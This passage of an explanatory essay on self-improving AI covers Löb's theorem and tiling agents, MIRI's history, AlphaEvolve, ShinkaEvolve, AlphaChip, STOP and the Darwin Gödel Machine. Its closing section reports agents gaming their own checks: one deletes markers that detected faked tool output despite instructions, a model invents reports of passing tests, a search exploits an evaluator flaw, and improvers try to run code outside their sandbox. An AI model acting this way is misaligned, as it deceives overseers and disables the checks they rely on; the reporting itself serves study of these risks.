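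The axioms are an even bigger problem. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It should be easy to prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry, and the agent can work out the route later. The proof may well be short, but it needs true axioms about shops, hunger and walking speeds. A better theorem prover would make the proof easier to find, but would not supply those axioms.

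Schmidhuber's group tried to build one. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with the researcher doing the work, who was collaborating with MIRI. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change itself, and has about 50 million opportunities per second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink considered that part solved. The next step was to give the system a formal description of its own operation, so that it could prove things about running code, including the theorem prover itself.

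Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle. After a rewrite, the machine will keep making changes whenever it finds proofs in favour of them. To count those future changes as improvements, it has to assume that whatever it proves will be true. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that a rewrite is good once the machine has proved the inequality, but the machine may be unable to do so without that assumption.

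### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem at MIRI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Imagine an agent that runs a power station and must never let it overheat. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions one by one, since working them out in advance would defeat the purpose of building something faster. It needs a general argument:

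- The successor will act only if it has proved from *T* that the action is safe.
- Whatever *T* proves is true.
- So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent would have to prove the second line from *T*, which Löb's theorem rules out. The line looks harmless because the agent already relies on *T* for everything it does.

Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "□*P* → *P*" ("if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true"), then *T* proves *P* itself. It applies to any *T* that can express enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. The derivation uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself:

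1. Let *S* mean "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". In symbols, *S* ↔ (□*S* → *P*). Gödel's methods show how to construct such a sentence.
2. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* also proves what *S* means, □*S* → *P*. And *T* can check its own proof of *S*, so it proves □*S* as well. From these two it proves *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
3. Now add self-trust, □*P* → *P*. Together with step 2, this gives □*S* → *P*.
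4. That is exactly what *S* means, so *T* has proved *S*.
5. Since *T* has proved *S*, it can also prove □*S*. By step 3, it then proves *P*.

The derivation works for any statement *P*. If *T* proved its own soundness for every statement, it would also prove "0 = 1" and "it is safe to switch off the cooling". An agent with this kind of self-trust would approve any action. An agent with consistent axioms can't have such trust, so it can't use the general argument to approve its successor, even if the successor would be safe.

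The simplest workaround is to give the successor weaker axioms. A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the first agent can approve the second, which can approve a still weaker third. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, which is the wrong direction for self-improvement.

### Partial repairs and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper gives two constructions that avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) summarises each as an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and their ability to prove things never falls below a set level.

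In one construction, based on an idea of Benja Fallenstein's, each agent proves that things will stay safe for *k* more steps, where *k* is an unspecified number. Its successor then only has to guarantee *k* − 1 steps. Because *k* could be any number, both agents can use the same axioms. But the guarantee covers only a finite, unspecified number of steps.

Too much trust in successors causes a different problem, which MIRI calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button eventually. If it can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, it doesn't need to press the button itself. Each successor can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

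*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests another approach, which is to let the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to judge particular conclusions before acting on them. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits, much as Lenat and the AERA team did. The drawback is that the system can never improve that code.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two that do not. To stay consistent, such a logic has to give up either some of its self-trust or one of the inference rules used to derive the contradiction, all of which look reasonable for an ideal reasoner. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) suggests that an agent could prove that safety proofs will exist in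 the future instead of proving safety directly. This seems to leave the last step, from "provably safe" to "safe", to the agent's designer.

All these repairs are for agents that reason by strict proof. Approving a better-informed successor is harder when both agents reason with probabilities, because a probability can fall as an agent learns more, while a valid proof stays valid. Yudkowsky called this an even deeper problem than the Löbian one, and the paper did not solve it. The paper also did not find a good rule for how agents with limited computing power should choose successors. Such an agent can't find the best possible successor, and accepting any that is good enough is too weak a standard. Yudkowsky considered the Gödel machine's rule for switching "underspecified".

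### Proof or testing

Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The argument for studying it anyway was an analogy with chess. A program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power would be useless in practice, but someone who couldn't describe one would have little hope of building a good player with limited power. One reader replied in the comments that there were so many possible designs for self-improving AI that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant.

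Steunebrink eventually moved away from proof too. The main objection, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, is that designers cannot fully describe the real environment or foresee where an agent will end up, so a proof may not apply when it matters. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), by Steunebrink and colleagues, adds that the usual approach focuses on whether an agent can prove that a proposed change is good and neglects the more important question of how the agent comes up with the change.

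Their alternative was "experience-based AI", which would need no proofs. Steunebrink (2017) proposes that a system should make small additions to what it has, treat them as tentative, rate them over time, and be able to reverse them. In the 2013 interview, Steunebrink had already compared this kind of development to bringing up children, with occasional tests and corrections.

The case against relying on tests is that they cover only a sample of situations, and some mistakes are irreversible. A change to the code that interprets an agent's goals could pass every test and then fail in a situation they didn't cover. Someone could reverse the change only if they noticed the problem in time. Steunebrink acknowledged in the same interview that it might be impossible to stop a flawed but powerful successor.

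Yudkowsky also argued that small risks add up over many changes. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand changes is about 63%. A series of proofs doesn't add risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, all the conclusions are true.

EURISKO's mistakes partly support each side. When it replaced the slower equality test in its code with the faster one, an attempt to prove that the two versions always gave the same results would have failed and exposed the bug. A proof requirement would not necessarily have stopped H59, the heuristic that added its name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. Doing so raised its score, and a proof of that would have been correct. Proof can rule out errors in code that has an exact specification, but it cannot show that the specification is what people want.

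Testing has been far more successful than proof at making systems more capable. The programs that have measurably improved themselves did so through tests, and nobody has shown a Gödel machine making a significant, useful rewrite. Even Schmidhuber's group now uses tests in its coding agents, and in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues present this approach as an approximation of the Gödel machine. This record doesn't answer Yudkowsky's concern, though, because when these programs made a bad change, people could usually discard it and start again.

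### MIRI after the tiling work

MIRI's research focused on mathematical foundations from 2013 to 2018. Tiling was one topic in a wider programme on how agents can reason about themselves and the world they are part of. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of those problems, includes a harder version of the tiling problem, in which an agent must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy.

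According to MIRI's own history, its leaders became pessimistic in 2020 about whether its existing research directions, or the field as a whole, would "bear fruit in time". This was a judgement about the pace of the work, not a finding that the mathematics was wrong. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought humanity, at its current level of ability, should not attempt technical alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. By June, MIRI (2024) had decided to part ways with its agent foundations researchers, who worked on problems like tiling. One reader objected that the point of pausing AI development would be to use the extra time for this kind of research.

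MIRI, which began with a plan to build a seed AI, now works mainly on communication and policy. It says that the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI is human extinction, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

Others still work on tiling, and the post *Seeking Collaborators* invites researchers to join that work. One commenter agreed that Löb's theorem matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research on systems whose basic learning method stays fixed, since it might be easier to show that those would behave well.

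## Searching for better algorithms, code and chips

In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reported that an AI system called AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. AlphaEvolve tried many variants of a piece of code and timed them, without first proving that any change would help.

Several groups have built systems that search for better neural networks, training methods, code and chip layouts. Each system proposes variants, an evaluator scores them, and the system uses the best ones to propose more. EURISKO designed its Traveller fleets in much the same way.

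In most of these projects, the part that proposes variants does not change, so a better chip layout or a faster program is not necessarily evidence that this part can itself be improved.

### Neural architecture search and AutoML-Zero

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at the former Google research group Google Brain, applied the method to neural networks in 2016. In their neural architecture search, a controller network generated designs for other networks, including details such as the size of each layer's filters and which layers to connect. Zoph and Le trained each proposed network to recognise small images, and used its accuracy on other images as the controller's reward. The controller gradually learned to propose designs like those that had scored well.

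The image search trained 12,800 networks, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. The best network got 3.65% of the test images wrong, 0.09 percentage points less than the best similar network designed by people.

The gains levelled off partly because people had chosen the available layers and connections from designs known to work, so most candidates were decent and few were much better than the rest. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search over similar options did about as well as leading search methods. The options also left out bigger ideas. A search over image filters could not have found the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which researchers at Google designed by hand in 2017.

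AutoML-Zero, published by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google in 2020, removed most of these restrictions. It started with empty programs and edited them at random, using about 65 basic mathematical operations. The test problems were so small that one processor core could score thousands of programs a second. The search rediscovered linear models, then two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and finally a few refinements such as averaging a network's weights over time.

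It was impressive that AutoML-Zero worked out how to train two-layer networks from scratch, but people had known how to do this since the 1980s. Random edits to a longer program rarely improve it, as Lenat had found with AM. AutoML-Zero's programs also had no loops or function calls, so the search could not practically produce many modern designs.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A language model can propose much better edits because it has learned what code usually does. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this advantage. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and typically needs only thousands of samples, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, changed one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model.

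The process goes as follows:

1. A person provides a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude.
2. A database selects one earlier program to improve and several others as inspiration. It favours programs with high scores but also keeps different kinds of program, partly by maintaining separate populations, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.
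3. A prompt sampler puts these programs into a prompt, along with their scores, instructions and any useful background such as research papers.
4. A language model proposes an edit, usually by quoting a passage of code and writing its replacement. The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the new program, often on easy tests first so that bad candidates fail cheaply. A single candidate can use around 100 hours of compute, which AlphaEvolve can spread over many machines.
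6. The program and its scores go into the database, and the process repeats.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered by removing them one at a time. On a matrix multiplication problem, results got worse when they started from the same program every time, removed background information from the prompts, or used only a small model.

Results also got worse without "meta prompt evolution", in which the language model suggests instructions for its own prompts and AlphaEvolve evolves them alongside the programs. This is modest evidence for the first of the four claims, since the system improved part of the process it used to find improvements. But the prompts were the only part of that process it could change, not the underlying models.

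AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. To find the new method, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, making 15 successive edits. Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

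### Savings in Google's data centres and training

The savings at Google came from more ordinary code. One example is the rule that helps Google's data centres choose a machine for each job. A machine can run out of processors while it still has plenty of memory, and the leftover memory is then useless. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

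Here *c* and *m* are the shares of the machine's free processors and free memory that the job needs. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would take the same share of both resources.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, since *c* and *m* are both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which leaves the large block of memory on the second for a job that needs it.

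Google evaluated candidate formulas in a simulator based on past workloads, tested the best one on more recent workloads, and then deployed it. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google measured this gain in live data centres as well as in the simulator, which is strong evidence that it is real.

AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program written to run very efficiently on a particular chip. This one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size and timed each version of the rule on real chips. Changing the tile size doesn't change the calculation, so no version could gain speed by producing a wrong answer. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on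 average than the experts' rule did, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

According to Novikov and colleagues, the search also took days, compared with several months of engineering by hand. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the manual work at weeks. Either way, the time saved could matter more in the long run than the 1%, because the engineers can spend it on something else.

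AlphaEvolve also produced two results that were less directly useful for training. It sped up FlashAttention, a kernel used in most language models, by 32% for a model already in service. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), although other design software independently found the same problem.

### How much one round speeds up the next model

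A training run that would have taken 100 days takes 99 with the faster kernel. If the run also gets a proportional share of the 0.7% of compute recovered in the data centres, it takes 99/1.007, or about 98.3 days. These published gains shorten the next model's training by 1% to 2%.

Speeding up the kernel can reduce training time only so far. If 23% faster means that it does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by about 19%. For this to save 1% of total training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of that total, so even eliminating its running time entirely would save only about 5%. Any further gains would have to come from other parts of the training code.

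If AlphaEvolve kept finding such parts and each round cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the original time. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of feedback takes months. At one round every six months, halving the time would take more than 34 years. This is only an illustration, since a better system might find many savings in each round, or the savings might run out.

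Faster training delivers the same Gemini model a day or two earlier, and that model is no better at proposing edits for AlphaEvolve. The test with only a small model suggests that a better model would help, but most of the work of making Gemini more capable happens outside AlphaEvolve. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues suggested that AlphaEvolve could contribute to this work if the next base model were trained on its output. They presented this as a natural next step, not something they had done.

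### Later results from Google

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers now used it regularly on the next generation of TPUs, and one of its circuit designs, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, went into the chip. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory for frequently used data, which had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra writing done by Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%.

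The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports large gains in training speed at other companies. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and drug discovery, used it to train models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. These results are not good evidence that Google would see similar gains, because experts had probably optimised Gemini's code much more thoroughly.

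*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes a related approach, in which teams of Gemini 4 agents redesigned algorithms for quantum computers. The agents cut the computation needed for one fusion energy simulation by a factor of 11.8 and reduced the memory it needs from 5,650 error-corrected qubits to 4,338, according to passages quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026). They also made a common routine, the calculation of arcsines, 290 times faster.

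This work combines search with the kind of proof that Schmidhuber wanted. Google has released the problem specifications and verified solutions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proofs concern the quantum algorithms, not changes to the agents that found them. The improvements are far larger than 1%, but they don't speed up Gemini's training.

### LLM-Squared and ShinkaEvolve

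Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that has since set up a laboratory for RSI, has applied the method more directly to training. In LLM-Squared, OpenAI's GPT-4 invented ways to train other language models. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes the work in full.

The task was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where people have marked one as better. Training reduces a "loss", a number that is lower when the model favours the better answers. The standard method, DPO, uses the loss log(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* measures how much more strongly the model favours the better answer than it did before training.

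GPT-4 saw several existing losses and their scores, then wrote a new one as code. The system used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters, scored the result on a conversation test called MT-Bench, and gave the score to GPT-4 before asking for another. It evaluated about 100 losses in all. The one that the team chose to promote, DiscoPOP, blends two formulas:

(1 − *s*) × log(1 + e^(−*x*)) + *s* × e^(−*x*)

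Here *s* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* increases, so the loss shifts from the standard formula to an exponential one.

DiscoPOP scored 7.916 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.888 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another conversation test, its answers beat GPT-4's in 13.21% of comparisons, against 11.23% for DPO, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point on each figure. But after a correction for answer length, DiscoPOP won 14.78% of comparisons, against 14.73% for an existing model that other developers had trained with DPO. So the improvement looks small and may depend on the DPO model used for comparison.

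The loss function with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.978, won only 10.68% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, fewer than DPO did. This is a risk of picking the best of 100 candidates on one test, since the winner may suit that particular test or have scored well by chance.

Sakana AI hopes eventually to run the process in a closed loop. LLM-Squared did not do this, because GPT-4 proposed the losses and graded the trained models but was never itself trained on the results.

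The company's later system, ShinkaEvolve, is an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve that needs far fewer samples. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (*ShinkaEvolve*, 2025) attribute this to three techniques. The system chooses which program to modify by weighing each program's score against the number of variants already made from it, so that it doesn't keep returning to the current best. It compares the code of each new proposal with earlier programs and rejects near-duplicates before spending compute on them. It also learns which of several language models proposes the most useful edits and uses that model more often.

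| Task | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius | 150 | Beat AlphaEvolve's solution |
| Design a scaffold for competition mathematics | 75 | Beat scaffolds designed by hand |
| Improve an AI's programs for coding contests | 50 | Raised scores by about 2.3% on average |
| Improve a loss for training language models | 30 | Beat a widely used loss |

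The last task is the most relevant to seed AI. Many large language models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Training can go wrong if the model sends most of the text to a few experts. ShinkaEvolve added a term to the loss that directs more text to experts receiving almost none. The term has more effect when text is spread unevenly across the experts overall.

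Testing each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters, so the search ran for only 30 rounds. Lange and colleagues then tried the winner on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and it still had an advantage. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* reports an average improvement of 1.73% across seven benchmarks. The test on a larger model is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are far bigger.

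Other groups can reproduce this kind of search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine. Good search methods have spread quickly, but all these systems still rely on language models that someone else trained at great expense.

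### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google has also used AI to arrange the parts of a chip. A chip consists of blocks, and a block may contain hundreds of large components, mostly memories, and millions of tiny logic gates. If connected parts are far apart, signals take longer to arrive and use more power. If too many wires pass through one area, they may not all fit.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues published Google's chip layout method in *Nature* in 2021, and the company later named it AlphaChip. A neural network reads a map of the connections between components and places the large ones on a grid, one at a time. Conventional software then places the logic gates. The layout's score depends on how long and crowded the wires are and how densely the parts are packed. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning adjusts the network to make choices that led to good scores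 more likely.

The network can train on earlier blocks before it starts on a new one. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip could produce a layout in under six hours that matched or improved on one made by human experts. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs.

Other specialists doubted that the method was better than existing software. Satrajit Chatterjee and others at Google wrote a paper in 2022 arguing that simpler methods did as well or better. Google declined to publish it and fired Chatterjee. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of the method and tested it on public designs. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique based on random changes, generally produced better layouts than the rebuilt method. Igor Markov, another chip design researcher, criticised the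 *Nature* paper for leaving out important details and the method for starting from positions that commercial software had produced.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not run the method properly. They said the group had skipped training on earlier blocks, used half as many graphics processors and about a twentieth as many processes gathering experience, and stopped before training had finished. They added that the public designs it tested used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips. *Nature* looked into the criticisms and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

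The reply makes it hard to judge AlphaChip, as Google runs it, by the San Diego tests. Google's use of the layouts in real chips also shows that its engineers consider them good enough to manufacture, but not that other methods would have done worse. A fair comparison would test AlphaChip and its rivals on the same modern designs with similar compute, with enough detail published for outsiders to repeat it.

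### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate much more of chip design. (Recursive is a different company.) Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, describes the goal in *Ricursive Intelligence* as self-improving systems, starting with chip design. The idea is for AI to design better chips, which are used to train better AI, which then designs the next chips.

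Ricursive Intelligence launched in December 2025 with $35 million and had raised $335 million in total by the following month, according to VKTR. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026) reports that the second round valued the company at $4 billion. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* notes that it had fewer than ten employees at the time and wanted to cut the time needed to design a chip from years to weeks.

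Sequoia Capital, another investor, estimates in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design. It puts the cost for the most advanced chips at $600 million to $650 million, of which 50% to 70% is human labour. Faster design could save time, but it would not shorten the whole loop to weeks, because a factory needs months to make such a chip, and someone then has to install it and train a model on it.

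The investment is based mainly on the founders' record. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* cites their work on four generations of TPUs at Google, where AlphaChip cut one stage of chip design from months to hours. That result is evidence about AlphaChip, not about Ricursive's loop, which is still a plan.

### Why the method needs a score

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that people usually have to write this evaluator themselves. That can be easy for a problem like circle packing, where the program checks that no circles overlap and adds up their radii. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it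 to valid solutions. People may therefore still have to define what makes an algorithm good even when AlphaEvolve finds it for them, which counts against the claim that little outside help is needed.

A score must also be practical to compute many times. AlphaEvolve can measure a kernel's speed thousands of times, but nobody can train a leading model thousands of times to compare designs. ShinkaEvolve's small models are a sensible substitute, although an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

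The search can also exploit mistakes in the evaluator. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system for speeding up code on graphics processors and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. The company later acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists changes that "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" among the problems the company has seen in self-improving systems.

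Language models can provide scores where no formula exists, and AlphaEvolve already lets them grade qualities such as the simplicity of a program. Such scores may help with small choices. A laboratory's choice of research direction for the next year is much harder to score, because the result may take a year to arrive and the laboratory can't repeat the year to test the alternatives.

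## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2023 several groups have built agents that edit their own scaffolds, so the program being improved is also the one making the improvements. This is the closest modern work has come to the original idea of seed AI, and it lets researchers test fairly directly whether an improver can be improved. The base model stays the same in all these experiments, which may limit the gains.

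### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The group, mainly from Stanford University and Microsoft Research, then gave the improver its own source code to improve.

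This requires a score for improvers. STOP uses an improver's average result on a set of tasks *D*:

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Each task has a starting solution *s* and a scoring function *u*, and *L* is the language model. The improver *I* works on every task, and *û* is the average score of the solutions it returns. In round *t*, the previous improver receives its own code as the solution and *û* as the scoring function:

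*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label for whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong and the program isn't given the positions that count. The program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the base model, average accuracy rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

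With the weaker GPT-3.5, average accuracy fell, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. The original improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, so the fall was not due to GPT-3.5 being worse at the puzzle. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes to the improver but wrote faulty code for them. One proposal was to replace bits of text in a program at random, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. Accuracy also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly, because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

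All three models started from the same improver, but only the strongest model could improve it. This is evidence against the claim that a modest start is enough.

Zelikman and colleagues also took one improver that GPT-4 had developed on the bit puzzle and tried it, unchanged, on five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, while the smallest gain was from 20.6% to 22.1%. The gains probably carried over because GPT-4 had mostly reinvented general search methods, such as keeping the best few candidates and developing each of them.

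A weakness of STOP's score is that it measures how well an improver does ordinary tasks, not how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that an improver can be good at one and not the other. They also say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model does not change.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist now at the University of British Columbia, had already argued for a much more ambitious version of this. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts the "manual AI approach", in which people design and assemble the parts of an intelligent system, with "AI-generating algorithms" that learn to produce general AI themselves. Such an algorithm would need to discover neural network designs and learning algorithms, and generate environments to learn in. Clune's precedent is evolution, a simple process that eventually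 produced human intelligence. This precedent supports starting with something simple, but doesn't suggest that the process would be fast or need few resources. In July 2026, Clune told Schlak that there was about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests and borrows from evolution the idea of keeping many variants. Clune was a senior author of the paper, a joint project of the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI.

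The system starts with a single coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them, which can only handle whole files. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent from its archive.
2. Diagnose a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the parent's code.
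3. Edit. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test. The child attempts ten programming tasks and, if it shows that it can still edit code, 50 more. On the main benchmark, the best agents attempt another 140.
5. Archive. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent in step 1 depends on a weight:

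*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

*α* is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents.

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. A 40% agent with no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it. The formula favours good agents that have no children yet, and it gives even poor agents some chance of being chosen.

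Two agents in the line of descent that led to the best agent scored lower than their parents. A method that kept only improvements would have discarded those two agents and lost everything that came from them.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. The best human-designed open-source agent with results checked by the SWE-bench team solved 51% of the same tasks, so the system roughly matched human designers who were using the same base model. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

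The improvements were sensible but unsurprising, since people had already built similar features into other coding agents. The agents learned to view a range of lines and replace a particular passage of text, whereas the first agent had to handle a whole file at once. They also made several attempts at a problem and asked a model to pick the best. Another edit made the agent try again if it had changed only the test files and not the program with the bug.

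Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row bears most directly on the first of the four claims. In that version, the original agent made all the edits, however good its descendants had become. The best SWE-bench score was 11 points lower than when improved agents edited themselves, and progress tapered off early. The improved agents also seem to have edited more reliably, since 51.3% of the children in the full method could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit.

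This is the best evidence so far that an improver can improve itself, but it is not very strong. The version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000 to run, and the full method cost more than twice as much. On 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so luck could explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

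The experiment also provides little evidence about whether gains fade. Scores were still improving late in the run, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether they would keep improving in a longer one. The agents also could not change everything that affected their progress. People had written the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and o1 decided what to work on.

### Agents that game their own checks

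In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to fix a fault in its base model, Claude. When the prompt got very long, Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, including reports that all tests had passed.

To detect invented tool results, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's program add special markers to its log whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements, such as removing false tool output from the text. Another scored 2 after only two edits because it had deleted the markers. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

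The agent had instructions not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checking code from it, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the agent could see the code.

EURISKO's H59 had exploited its scoring in much the same way, and STOP had similar problems. In one early experiment, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. In another, Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 10,000 new versions of the improver. About 0.4% of them tried to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain it, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. A warning in the code made no significant difference. Sakana AI now says that agents finding shortcuts around their constraints are part of the central engineering problem of RSI.

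People noticed the cheating in all these cases, partly because it was crude, and a perfect score after two edits is suspicious. An agent that weakened its own test slightly and gained two points might get into the archive without anyone looking at it.

### Better parents and editable editors

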